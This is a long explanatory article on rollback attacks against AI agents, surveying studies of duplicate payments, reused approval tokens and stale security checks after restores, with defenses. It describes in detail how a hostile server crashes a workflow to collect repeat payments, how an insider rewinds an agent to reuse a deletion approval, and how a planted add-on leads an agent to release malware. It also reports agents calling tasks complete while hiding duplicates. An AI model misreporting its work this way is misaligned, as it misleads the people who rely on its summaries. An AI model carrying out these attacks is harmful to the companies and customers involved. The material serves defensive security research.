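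Li proves that the difficulty with late execution does not come from a lack of care. Suppose an agent sends a payment without a key, and the request times out. There are two possibilities: either the request is lost and the bank will never carry it out, or it is still on its way and the bank will carry it out after a delay *δ*. The bank's list of payments shows new entries after a lag *λ*. The agent can base its decision only on what it observes. Li's first proposition says that if the agent always completes the task within time *T* when the request is lost, it will pay twice when the request is merely late and

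$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

The proof compares what the agent sees when a request is lost with what it sees when the request is late. If the request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, so it must do this within time *T*. If the request is late, the agent has seen the same timeout and the same list without the payment by then, so it also sends the request again. The bank later carries out the original too. For instance, if an agent always finishes within ten minutes and the list lags by two, a request that takes thirteen minutes to arrive will cause a second payment.

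An agent can avoid this result by not guaranteeing that it will finish, for instance by asking a person. It can also avoid it by waiting, if it knows the longest possible delay. Li tested waiting with four of the models. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds plus the known lag before checking gave the correct result in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait gave the correct result in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took about 50 simulated minutes on average. The exact figure depends on the range of delays Li chose, but few real services publish a maximum delay.

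The second proposition assumes that the service carries out at most one request per key, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent that keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives confirmation will then produce the effect exactly once under every kind of fault. At most one copy of the request can take effect because all copies, including any that are late or delivered twice, have the same key. At least one does because the agent doesn't stop until it receives confirmation.

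Both assumptions about the key can fail in practice. Stripe, Chargebee and Nuvei stop recognizing a key after a time limit, so the proof does not cover repeats that arrive later. The agent must also use the same key every time, which it cannot do if the restore has erased the key.

Li then changed the simulated services so that all eleven types of request that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, up from two in the original version. With no other change, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. Late execution fell from 61% to 9% and double delivery from 74% to 7%. The models included a key in 98% of episodes without being told to. Li added this comparison after registering the study's hypotheses, so it is exploratory, but the drop is large and the proof predicts it.

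The software around the model had less influence. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, against 26% for a minimal harness with the same models. But when the harness automatically repeated failed requests without telling the model, the share of episodes with the correct result fell from 72% to 50%. A protective layer that checked the records before each retry helped the weakest of the four models. However, it made GPT-6 Sol less likely to ask a human about late requests, and the model's duplicate rate for those requests rose from 50% to 71%. When every service accepted keys and this layer attached them, agents got the correct result in 99% of episodes.

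Anyone relying on the agents' own summaries would have missed most of the duplicates in the main experiment. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

None of the 25,930 episodes includes a restore, so LIMBO's agents still have the first request in their history, along with the timeout and any key they used. This history prompts them to check the records and lets them reuse the key. In Li's breakdown of repeated requests after late execution, when every service accepted keys, agents reused the original key in 432 cases, and none led to a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% led to a duplicate. In only two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both led to a duplicate. An agent that makes up its own key and then loses it in a restore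 would also repeat the request with a different key, and would do so every time.

The 0.5% rate for a lost confirmation therefore does not indicate how often a restored agent would pay twice. Double delivery is a closer comparison because there, as after a restore, the agent sees no error that would make it check. If a "payment started, outcome unknown" record survived the restore, the agent would be closer to LIMBO's conditions, and a frontier model would then probably check the bank's ledger, though Li did not test this. The first proposition would still apply, because if the agent restarts within seconds and the bank is still processing the payment, the payment will not yet be in the ledger and only the original key can prevent the duplicate.

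## How a rollback attack differs from ordinary failure recovery

A rollback attack deliberately causes or uses a restore to make an agent repeat an action or reuse a permission when it should not. An agent can pay a $500 invoice twice by accident if its machine runs out of memory at the wrong moment, and an attacker who profits from the second payment can cause the same sequence on purpose. The agent's software behaves the same way in both cases, but in an attack, the attacker decides when the restore happens and who gets the money.

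### Two kinds of attacker

Zheng and colleagues describe one attacker who runs an outside service that the agent contacts during its task. In their example, a user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Bob, and the agent sends the money and asks a service Bob controls to confirm receipt. After the money arrives, the service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends another $500 with a new reference number. Bob has no access to the restore feature and only has to cause a failure that the framework will recover from.

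The other attacker is an insider, such as an employee, who can use the rewind feature and doesn't need a crash. The employee lets the agent finish an action, rewinds it to an earlier checkpoint and gives it new instructions. The restored agent may still hold a permission it has already used, so the employee can direct it to do something nobody approved.

Neither attacker has to alter a checkpoint, break the restore code or compromise the bank. Wu and colleagues make similar assumptions in their threat model. Their attacker knows the workflow, has read the framework's public documentation, and can cause a recoverable failure and influence some of the agent's inputs or some services' responses. The attacker cannot change the stored checkpoints, alter how a restore works or forge an approval. Encrypting the checkpoints or checking them for tampering would not help, because the agent resumes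 from a genuine one.

Requiring a person to start the recovery does not necessarily make a framework safer. Wu and colleagues attacked the Hermes agent using an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to recommend its rollback command if a later step failed. The user then ran the command, as anyone following the agent's advice might.

### Two payments under one approval

Wu and colleagues carried out an attack like Bob's on a LangGraph workflow. They based the payment steps on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing how well agents withstand attacks. The workflow checks an invoice, obtains the user's approval, submits the payment, verifies the receipt and records the transaction. The payment service works as intended, but the receipt comes from a remote server that the attacker controls. The attacker can also see when the payment has gone through, as a payee normally can.

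The weakness is in how the workflow groups these steps. A single node both submits the payment and verifies the receipt, so LangGraph saves no checkpoint between the two. The attack then runs as follows:

| Event | Latest checkpoint | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the invoice | Approved, not yet paid | No payment |
| The payment node submits the payment | Approved, not yet paid | One payment |
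| The attacker's server returns a failure instead of a receipt, so the node cannot finish | Approved, not yet paid | One payment |
| LangGraph recovers and runs the payment node again | Approved, not yet paid | Two payments |

The approval is genuine, but the user gave it for one payment. Wu and colleagues call the second payment an invalid recovery transition. The workflow did pass through the restored state, but no uninterrupted run could have taken the next step, because the first payment would have used up the approval.

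The payment service is an easier target than Bob's bank in Zheng and colleagues' example, because the repeated request in the LangGraph workflow has no stable idempotency key. Bob's bank compares reference numbers, but that prevented none of the ten duplicates in their test.

The attack also requires the agent to contact the hostile server after the payment and before the next save. If the receipt check had its own node, and LangGraph finished saving before that node started, the same error would make LangGraph repeat only the receipt check. The error would also be harmless if the payment node recorded "receipt unavailable" as an ordinary result and finished. But putting the payment and its receipt in one node is a natural choice for a developer who thinks of them as one piece of work. Wu and colleagues show that the attack works on a workflow built this way, but they did not measure how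 many companies run agents that depend on a payee's server at this point.

### How an attack changes the risk

| | Accident | Hostile outside service | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of failure | Nobody chooses it | The attacker chooses it, just after the action takes effect | No failure needed; the insider chooses the checkpoint |
| Repetition | Only if the same fault recurs | After every restore, until a limit or a person stops it | As often as the insider can rewind |
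| Other services | Unreliable but honest | At least one is dishonest | All may be honest |
| Records of the action | The outside service has more actions than the agent remembers | The same | The same, plus a rewind if the system logs it |

The choice of moment makes the biggest difference. For accidents, the expected number of duplicate payments is roughly

$$D = n\,p\,q$$

An ordinary failure can cause a duplicate payment if it falls between a payment and the save that records it, because the agent may then pay again. The chance that it pays again was about 0.93 in the payment workflows that Wu and colleagues had act before saving. If such a failure follows one in 100,000 payments, a company that makes 100,000 payments can expect about one duplicate, and it may reasonably decide to ask for a refund when that happens rather than rebuild its software.

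Suppose that ten of those payments go to a dishonest supplier whose server provides the receipts. For these ten, *p* is close to 1, so the supplier can expect about nine duplicates. The company's overall duplicate rate is still about one in 10,000, which may look acceptable in a monthly report. But nearly all the extra money goes to this supplier, who can save the attack for its largest invoices.

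More reliable machines and networks lower *p* for accidents, but an attacker who controls the receipt server can cause the failure deliberately. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on *q*, which a company can't learn from its crash statistics. To measure *q*, the company has to trigger a failure in the gap and see what the agent does.

Random testing can miss the danger of a rollback attack because an attacker would deliberately choose when to restore and pick a task that makes lasting changes through outside services. Wu and colleagues restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 benchmark runs and found an unrecorded external effect in only 40 of them, or 2.3%. They attribute this mainly to the choice of tasks, few of which made such changes.

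Developers let a system retry several times so that it can get through a short outage, but an attacker can use those retries to collect extra payments. If the hostile server fails after every payment and the bank does not recognize the repeats, a limit of five retries lets the supplier collect $3,000 for a $500 invoice. A careful supplier might stop after one duplicate, since a single extra payment is easier to explain.

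Dishonesty also limits what the agent can learn by checking. The service records in Li's simulated workplace were sometimes late but never false. An agent that asks Bob's server whether Bob has been paid will get whichever answer benefits Bob, so it has to ask the bank instead. A developer who has planned only for outages may not have thought much about which one the agent should ask.

A single duplicate transfer could be an accident or an attack, and the agent's history and the bank's ledger look the same either way. Zheng and colleagues note that each transfer looks legitimate by itself because it has its own reference number. Luitel (2026) describes a more general gap in such records, using the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none links the charge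 to the user's task. A restore makes the problem worse because the agent's own history may not contain the first payment.

A pattern across many payments may reveal intent. If one supplier's server regularly fails just after the money arrives, and the supplier never mentions the overpayments, the outages are unlikely to be accidental. An investigator can see this pattern only if the company keeps the failed responses somewhere that a restore does not erase and compares them with the bank's ledger. If the suspected attacker is an insider, a log of who rewound the agent, when, and to which checkpoint would be more useful.

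### Old state on trusted hardware

Security researchers were studying rollback attacks before AI agents made payments. Much of their work concerns trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. The isolated program usually has to store its data on an ordinary disk, so it encrypts the data and hands it to the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can't read or change the data, but can give the program an old copy, which passes every cryptographic check because it was once current. *Memoir* (2011), by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, gives the example of a password checker that an attacker rolls back to undo a password change.

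The usual defense is to check that the saved state is the most recent one. The hardware keeps a counter that can only go up, and the program writes the counter's value into each saved state. When the program restarts, it rejects any state whose number does not match the counter. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) argue that one machine cannot do this efficiently, so they have several machines help each other. To defeat their system, an attacker would have to reset all of the machines to their initial state. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a security design that also uses counters to ensure that a restore starts from the most recent state.

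This test would not stop the LangGraph attack. The checkpoint from before the payment is the most recent one, because the hostile server prevented LangGraph from saving another. The checkpoint is out of date compared with the bank's ledger, which a counter on the agent's own machine does not track.

A freshness test would catch the insider's rewind, but it would also block every user rewinding to correct a mistake. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier defenses for cloud applications, which treat all rollback as malicious and so prevent legitimate recovery from corruption or a wrong setting. Agent frameworks offer rewinding as a feature, so their developers can't reject every old checkpoint and have to decide what a restored agent may do.

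The attackers assumed in the two settings also differ greatly in strength. In *Memoir*, the attacker can run any code outside the protected program, read and replace anything on the disk, and switch off the power at any moment, while Bob needs only a web server that the agent will contact.

Parno and colleagues anticipated deliberate crashes. If a computer fails after the counter goes up but before the new state reaches the disk, a program with a simple counter will reject every saved copy of its state and never run again. Letting the program repeat its last request after a crash would avoid this, but they point out that an attacker could exploit it by "claiming (or causing) a crash" and then supplying a different request. An attacker guessing passwords could use this to erase the record of each wrong guess. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a study of protected storage, describes an attacker who gets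 unlimited guesses by repeatedly crashing the program and restoring its disk to a point before it counted the last one. It also notes that the recovering program cannot distinguish such an attack from a harmless crash.

*Memoir* permits a repeat only if the request is the same as before. It also requires the program to be deterministic and generates any random numbers from a saved seed, so the same state and request always produce the same result. An attacker who forces a repeat therefore learns nothing new.

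If an agent repeated its actions exactly after a restore, it would send the same payment request with the same reference number, and a bank that checked the number would not pay again. But a restored model may write a different request. Exact repetition is harmless in *Memoir* because the protected program only returns an answer it has already given, but an identical payment request can move money twice if the bank does not recognize it as a repeat.

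### Repeated random values in virtual machines

Restoring a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, caused almost the opposite security problem. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek studied the effects of starting a virtual machine repeatedly from the same snapshot. Their attacks, like those on agents, work whether the attacker forces the restore or exploits one that someone else started.

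In one experiment, researchers opened Firefox, took a snapshot, and restored it before visiting each of two secure websites. Firefox sent both sites the same secret value in all three trials. The browser derives its encryption keys from this value, so the operator of one site could have decrypted the user's connection to the other. The problem disappeared if the user moved the mouse far enough before connecting, because Firefox used mouse movements for fresh randomness.

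Web servers had a similar weakness. A secure server signs part of each new connection with a secret key, and the signing method Ristenpart and Yilek studied needs a new random number every time. Each signature gives an observer an equation with two unknowns, the key and the random number. If the restored server reuses a random number for a different message, the observer has two equations for the same two unknowns and can calculate the key. They compared the sessions from five restores in pairs. With VirtualBox, all ten pairs repeated the random number, and with VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on the setup.

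In the virtual machine case, the harm came from reusing an old random value, whereas Bob profits because the agent draws a new one. An encryption secret must be different for every connection, but a payment reference must stay the same when an agent repeats a payment. Drawing fresh randomness after every restore would address the virtual machines' problem, but it would give the agent a new reference and let the duplicate payment through. An agent that resumes from a full copy of its machine's memory may need new values for its encrypted connections and old ones for the payments it has already attempted.

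Ristenpart and Yilek's other remedy suits payments better. They combine the random value *R* with the details *d* of the operation and use the result in its place:

$$R' = \mathrm{HMAC}(R,\ d)$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines *R* with a message to produce a number, *R′*, that nobody can predict without knowing *R*. A restored machine that reuses *R* gets the same *R′* for the same message and a different one for any other message. This method was designed for encryption and signatures, but a harness could calculate idempotency keys the same way from a stored secret and the invoice installment number. The restored agent would then send the same key for the same payment, and outsiders could not guess the key from the invoice number.

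### A known reliability bug under a new name?

A skeptic could argue that calling this an attack adds nothing, because software has always been able to charge people twice. Inngest, which sells software for workflows that survive failures, describes the same double charge without any attacker. Most of the problems Zheng and colleagues collected from 12 frameworks also read like ordinary bugs, such as a CrewAI team that ran twice and sent its emails again. OpenClaw did issue a security advisory, but it concerned incoming messages that the agent could process twice if someone resent them, which does not require a restore.

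In both Bob's attack and an ordinary failure, the duplicate payment results from the same missing record. A company that reliably sends the same idempotency key to an honest bank is protected against both for as long as the bank keeps the key. The distinction matters when a company has only reduced the problem. Buying more reliable servers, accepting a low average rate of duplicates and limiting retries to five are sensible responses to accidents, but a dishonest supplier can still make money under all of them. A developer who sees the double payment only as a reliability bug will probably give it too low a priority.

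An employee can carry out a rollback attack when nothing has failed, using a rewind feature that works as intended and that they have permission to use. A stable idempotency key only catches duplicate requests, so it would not stop the employee from using an old approval for a different action. Preventing this requires checking what the approval covers and whether someone has already used it.

A better reason for skepticism is that, as of October 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported a loss from a deliberate rollback attack on an AI agent. Zheng and colleagues used simulated services, and Wu and colleagues built their attacks as demonstrations.

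The closest documented loss to one from a rollback attack was an accident. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes an agent called Wilde that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and talked to strangers online. According to SolanaFloor, a crash prevented the agent's software from saving its memory. After the restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but no longer had a record of its wallet balance or of the 52 million tokens a stranger had given it. Someone then asked it for about $320 to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the tokens, checked its balance only afterward, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase, and sent them all.

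The developer at first suspected an exploit, but neither account indicates that the person who asked for money had caused the crash. Wilde did not repeat a payment, and the developer had started a new session rather than restoring a checkpoint. The case still shows that resuming an agent with only part of its memory and its wallet unchanged can be expensive.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. An attack that paid Bob twice would leave the same records as an accident, so the company would probably ask for its money back and report a bug to the framework's developers. Perhaps few criminals have tried this attack, because a false invoice is a simpler way to steal from a company whose agent pays its bills.

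## Approvals and security checks that survive a restore

An employee may be able to rewind an agent and reuse an old approval for a different action, depending on how the outside service checks the approval.

An approval in an agent system may be an entry in the agent's own state, such as "invoice approved" in the LangGraph workflow that paid twice. It may also be a token, a string of characters that an approval service issues and the agent attaches to its request. A single-use token should stop working after it authorizes one action.

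If the harness saves a checkpoint between an approval and the action it permits, the checkpoint records the approval as unused. Once the agent acts, its current state shows the approval as used, but the checkpoint does not. A restore brings back the unused approval and removes the agent's memory of using it.

### A deletion approval used for another customer

Zheng and colleagues call this authority resurrection. In their example, a customer named Alice has asked a company to delete her data under the GDPR, the European data protection law. A malicious employee operates the agent that handles her request.

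| Event | Agent's state | Customer data |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves the deletion of Alice's data | Holds an unused token; the framework saves a checkpoint | Complete |
| The agent deletes Alice's data | Token marked as used | Alice's data gone |
| The employee rewinds the agent to the checkpoint | Holds an unused token, no memory of the deletion | Alice's data gone |
| The employee tells the agent to delete another customer's data, and it presents the same token | Token marked as used | Both customers' data gone, if the service accepts the token |

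The token is genuine, and a manager approved issuing it. The company's approval log contains one approval, for Alice, but its execution log contains two deletions. Zheng and colleagues point out that an auditor would have to compare the two logs to find the discrepancy.

Whether the last step succeeds depends on how the service checks the token. A digital signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has altered it. The signature remains valid after the agent uses the token, so a service that checks only the signature will accept the token any number of times. Checking only the signature is convenient because every server can do it without consulting a shared database.

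A service can instead keep a record of spent tokens. Before acting, it looks up the token and marks it as spent in one indivisible operation, so several processes cannot use the same approval at once. The employee's rewind does not change this record because it is stored on the service's computers.

Zheng and colleagues tested both checks with a simulated approval service. When the service checked only the signature, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When it also checked a list of revoked tokens, it rejected every attempt, though they do not say how many there were.

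Two trials are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack would work. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 successes out of 2 runs from about 16% to 100%, and an attack that worked half the time would succeed in both trials a quarter of the time. The small sample matters little for the service, because the same token passes the same signature check every time. The agent's behavior is less certain, because a model might notice that the manager had approved a different deletion and refuse to continue. Two runs with one model cannot show how often that happens. Such refusals would be a poor defense anyway, since the employee can rewind after one and reword the instruction.

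### A new token for an old approval

Recording which tokens have been used is not enough if the agent can get another token for the same approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The agent uses a token to make the transfer, which succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent asks for authorization again, and an issuer that tracks only tokens gives it a new one. The agent then makes a second transfer, so $1,000 has moved on a single approval for $500, even though each token authorized only one transfer.

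A restored agent can make the same request if its checkpoint contains the user's confirmation but not the token. The issuer therefore has to recognize the approval behind the token. In Xu and colleagues' design, CapLease, it keeps a record

$$\alpha = (\sigma,\ e_u,\ b)$$

in which *σ* identifies the action, including the user, the complete details of the request and its target, *e*ᵤ identifies the moment when the user confirmed it, and *b* is the number of times the agent may carry it out. For an ordinary single-use approval, *b* is 1. The database accepts only one record for each combination of *σ* and *e*ᵤ, so when the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and grants nothing new.

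Xu and colleagues tested the design with retries, simultaneous requests and crashes, including 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted processes. Issuers that tracked only tokens let agents get new authorization for an action that had already used up its approval, while CapLease did not. A second system, which kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, provided the same protection, so the protection depends much more on the records than on the token's format.

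*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) applies a similar rule to copied and restored workflows. The same tool action may appear at several points after a restore, but only the first call creates an authorization, and later calls refer to that authorization.

These rules depend on recognizing the user's original decision. Suppose a LangGraph node restarts and shows its approval request again. If the user thinks the first click failed and approves again, a system that gives the second click a new identifier will count it as a separate decision. For this reason, Xu and colleagues require a repeated confirmation request to keep its original identifier. A harness could also tell the user that the bank has already received a payment under the earlier approval.

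### Why naming the target is not enough

The employee's attack on the second customer depends on a token that does not specify whose data the agent may delete. If the token named Alice, a service that checked the request against the token would refuse to delete the second customer's data, even if it kept no record of used tokens. Security researchers describe this as binding an approval to an action.

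*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a similar requirement in European payment rules as a model for agents. When a customer confirms a remote payment with a code, the code must be specific to the amount and payee that the customer sees. Changing either invalidates the code.

This linking alone would not stop a restored agent from paying a $500 invoice twice, because the second request has the same amount and payee as the first and so matches the approval. Kodathala and colleagues therefore treat binding and single use as separate properties. A single-use approval without binding can still authorize one payment to the wrong person.

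Repeating some actions is less serious. Deleting Alice's data again does nothing if the data is already gone. But if she returns as a customer a month later and the company reuses her old account number, the same token could authorize the deletion of her new data, because the approval still matches the account even though its contents have changed.

Existing agent systems often don't tie an approval to the exact action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the ways people control agents, LangChain's approval feature and ChatGPT Actions tie an approval to the tool rather than to the literal command. An approval that records only "use the deletion tool" applies to every customer. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that executes an agent's steps, and could measure approval binding in eight. In four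 of these, whoever resumed the run, a hook (code that runs automatically at a set point) or the stored history could change the action after a person had approved it. A restore is one way to resume a run, so such a system may carry out a different request from the one it showed the manager.

Strict binding can also block an honest agent. If a restored model rewords the payment's description, a check that compares every character will reject a payment the manager approved. Kodathala and colleagues' design avoids this by routing all important tool calls through a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway converts each call into a standard description, shows it to the user and has the user's phone sign a checksum of it. It then carries out the stored description and ignores any later version from the agent.

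In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs based on the AgentDojo test set, the gateway stopped altered requests and attempts to reuse an approval. Approvals not tied to a particular request let these attacks through every time. The approvers were simulated people and language models, so these results do not show how often a real manager would approve a harmful request that the gateway displayed correctly.

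### When the record of spent tokens is restored

A service's record of spent tokens is outside the agent's recovery boundary, but operators also back up and restore services. If an operator restores the approval service from yesterday's backup, the service may treat every token spent since then as unused.

Zheng and colleagues cite a report of this kind about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets and controls access to them. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, Vault automatically revokes a single-use token after one request. In 2024, a user reported in GitHub issue 28378 that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore. The user had already used it for the request that created the snapshot, and the issue's title describes the restored token as "irrevocable".

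Timing probably explains this. Vault has to accept the token before it can create the snapshot, and it can finish revoking the token only after the request ends. A snapshot taken between those two moments would include a token that is partly used but not yet revoked. An operator who takes backups with one-time tokens would routinely produce such a copy, even without an attack.

The report is better evidence that restoring a security service can undo its record of what it has revoked than that authority resurrection occurs in production systems. Zheng and colleagues treat it as proof of authority resurrection, but its title describes only a token that comes back and cannot be revoked. That does not establish that anyone could use the token for another request. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing this or say whether HashiCorp has corrected the fault.

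Restoring only the data that is needed reduces the danger. HashiCorp's *Recover discrete data from a snapshot* describes a feature of the paid version of Vault that recovers individual secrets without returning the whole cluster (the group of servers that run Vault together) to its state in the snapshot. An operator who needs one deleted password can recover it without changing the token records. But if the entire cluster is lost, the operator may have to restore everything.

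Xu and colleagues' guarantee explicitly assumes that nobody rolls back the ledger, their database of approvals. One way to handle a full restore is to number the periods between restores, store the current number where a restore won't change it, and write it into every approval. After a restore, the operator raises the number and the service rejects all approvals from earlier periods. People then have to repeat any approvals the agent had not yet used, which is inconvenient but probably acceptable after a rare failure.

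*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) sets a comparable rule for returning an agent to an earlier version. The operator may restore the old version promptly, but that version needs new authorization records and cannot recover permissions or budgets already spent.

### A test approval applied to a real mailbox

A restore can carry a single-use approval into the wrong circumstances, and it can do the same with other judgments, such as a passed security check or an agent's finding that a mailbox is safe for testing. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution continuity" for the requirement that such judgments remain consistent with the history that justified them. They demonstrated two violations of this requirement that did not involve a token.

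In one test, the coding agent Cline had to prepare a move between mail systems. It could create forwarding rules in a disposable test mailbox, but was only supposed to read the real one. The command for creating a forwarding rule did not name a mailbox and applied to whichever one the mail service had recorded as active. An attacker controlled a separate service that checked compatibility but could not change mailboxes or create rules.

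| Event | What Cline's task history indicates | Active mailbox at the mail service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares the rule, and Cline saves a checkpoint | Create a rule in the test mailbox | Test |
| The agent creates the rule | Rule created in the test mailbox | Test |
| The agent selects the real mailbox for a compatibility check | Reading the real mailbox | Real |
| The attacker's service causes a failure, and the user restores the task history | Create a rule in the test mailbox | Real |
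| The agent creates the rule again | Rule created in the test mailbox | Real |

After the last step, the mail service forwards emails from the active mailbox, although the user had authorized the rule only for the disposable one. Cline restored its history correctly, and the mail service correctly applied the command to the active mailbox. Wu and colleagues used a controlled test service, so no actual company's mail was involved.

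A record that the agent had already created the rule would have stopped this attack. It would not have helped if the failure had come before the first attempt, because the agent would still have had a valid reason to create the rule. Putting the mailbox's identifier in the command is more reliable, because a repeated command would then create the rule in the test mailbox, whichever mailbox was active.

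"The active mailbox" is one of many expressions whose meaning depends on when the agent uses them. Wu and colleagues examined 1,735 benchmark runs and counted 1,357 such references in saved state. The most common were "now" (222 occurrences) and "current state" (178). They recommend replacing each reference with a specific time, object or version before saving.

A saved judgment can become outdated even if it names the exact person it applies to. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company before a restore, the list still identifies that person correctly, but they are no longer entitled to the documents. The agent has to check the company's current records before it sends anything.

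### A clean scan result for infected files

The other violation was the attack on Hermes in which an add-on recommended the rollback command. Hermes had to remove malicious code from a software project, check the result and release it. The attacker could not alter the security checker. Hermes saves files before it changes them, so its checkpoint contained the infected version.

The agent removed the malicious code, and the checker correctly passed the cleaned files. A later step failed because the add-on had directed the agent to a missing file. The user rolled Hermes back to the checkpoint, which restored the infected files but left the passing result in the agent's state. The agent therefore skipped the check and released the malicious code as safe.

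Hermes's rollback normally removes the latest turn of the conversation too, but that is not enough when the result of a check survives elsewhere in the agent's state. Wu and colleagues also checked their add-on with a recent detector of malicious add-ons, which did not flag it. This is only one detector and one add-on, but the miss is understandable because advice to use a product's own recovery command does not look much like an attack.

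A spent mark would not have prevented the release, because the agent had never released the project before. The passing result needed to identify the files it referred to. The checker could store a checksum *h* of the files it scanned, and the release program would then calculate the checksum again and continue only if

$$h(F_{\text{release}}) = h(F_{\text{scanned}})$$

where *F* stands for the project's files. The infected files have a different checksum from the cleaned ones, so the release stops whatever the agent's history contains. The release program has to make the comparison itself, since a restored agent could also have an old record of having made it.

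If the user later restores the cleaned files, their checksum matches again and the old scan result is as good as it was before, at least until an update lets the checker detect new kinds of malware. A single-use approval, however, should stay used once the agent has used it, even if everything else returns to its earlier state. *Matoi* (2026), a design for authorizing agents, likewise allows evidence about a value to apply again when the value returns to what it was, but does not revive an earlier authorization.

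A restore can also erase a check that failed. Wu and colleagues describe a release agent that runs a random selection of a project's tests. One selection finds a defect, but the agent fails before it saves the result. After the restore, the agent draws another selection, which misses the defect, and releases the project. If each selection has a probability *m* of missing the defect, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is

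$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With *m* at 20%, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one pass. An attacker who can force restores can therefore retry until the check passes. The same applies to a manager's refusal if a restored agent can ask again as though for the first time. The system should therefore store failed checks and refusals in the same place as used approvals.

### What an approval has to record

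These cases show what a service must know before it acts on an approval from a restored agent. The approval must identify the action, its target, the version of the target that the person or program reviewed, and when the approval expires. It also needs its own identifier, so that a record outside the recovery boundary can show whether the agent has already used it. The service must then compare all of this with the request and the target's current state. The following table shows which of these checks would have prevented each case.

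| Case | Action and target | Version | Spent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's approval used for another customer | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Two $500 payments under one approval | No | No | Yes |
| Test forwarding rule applied to the real mailbox | Yes, if the service checks which mailbox is active | No | Yes, because the agent had already created the rule |
| Infected files released with a clean scan | No | Yes | No |

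An expiry time would limit all four but not reliably stop any of them. It helps most against an employee who rewinds an agent days later and least against a hostile server that causes a crash seconds after a payment. The service has to use its own clock, because the agent may be running in a restored sandbox whose clock is still wrong.

CapLease's full record covers most of the list. Besides the action, the confirmation and the number of uses, it contains a validity period, an identifier, the session and task in which the agent may use the approval, and version numbers for the company's policy and the tool's format. It has no separate field for the version of the file or other object that the agent acts on, but a developer could include a checksum in the request details.

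The service also has to choose whether to mark an approval as used before or after the action, which raises the same difficulty as saving before or after a payment. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, takes the cautious option, so one attempt uses up the permit for a call even if the tool fails. Asking the manager again is a small inconvenience when the task is deleting a customer's data, but it may delay an urgent Friday evening payment until Monday.

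Xu and colleagues add an intermediate state. Before the agent contacts the bank, the ledger marks the approval as "prepared" and calculates an idempotency key from the approval's identifier. After a crash, the agent may retry only with that key, and the ledger marks the approval as "committed" when it receives a receipt containing the key. The key survives the restore because it comes from the ledger rather than the agent's memory. If the bank ignores idempotency keys, the ledger can still refuse a new authorization, but a retry under the existing one may move the money twice.

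## What tests of existing agent frameworks found

Researchers built workflows to demonstrate most of the failures described so far. To find out how common the weakness is, researchers have also collected users' bug reports, crashed and resumed several frameworks under controlled conditions, and restored checkpoints from ordinary benchmark runs.

### Bug reports from 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues collected reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in 12 agent frameworks and tools. They list at least 45 reports and give one main finding for each framework. Only some of these findings involve a restore:

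| Cause, judged by the main finding | Frameworks and number of reports |
|---|---|
| Resume, rewind or undo | LangGraph (8 or more), Google's Agent Development Kit (4), Cursor (4) |
| Tool runs again after the user grants permission | Claude Code (5) |
| A message arrives again or a sender retries | OpenClaw (6), n8n (3) |
| A run, step or call happens twice, with no restore mentioned | CrewAI (5), AutoGen (3), OpenAI Agents (3), LiveKit (2), OpenHands (1), Vercel AI (1) |

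By this sorting, about 16 of the 45 reports concern restores, though individual reports may differ from their framework's main finding. In Cursor, undoing one agent's changes reverted the work of unrelated agents, so the restore reset too much, rather than too little as in a double payment. The report cited for LiveKit describes duplicate requests to the model, which cost money but don't necessarily repeat any action in the outside world.

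Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose the frameworks or searched for reports. A popular framework with a public bug tracker will collect more complaints than an obscure one, so LangGraph's eight reports and OpenHands's one are weak evidence of which is safer. The survey does show that users of many frameworks have run into repeated actions without looking for a security flaw. One of its supporting sources, which Zheng and colleagues call an industry study, is a blog post by Diagrid, a company that sells an alternative to checkpoints.

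Zheng and colleagues also report that a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the re-execution problem and acknowledged that it is architecturally difficult to fix. They cite issue 6208, opened in September 2025, whose title describes a fairly narrow change. When a node pauses for several answers from people, LangGraph would wait for all of them before rerunning the node. If a payment node needs approval from two managers, this would prevent a rerun after the first answer but not after the second.

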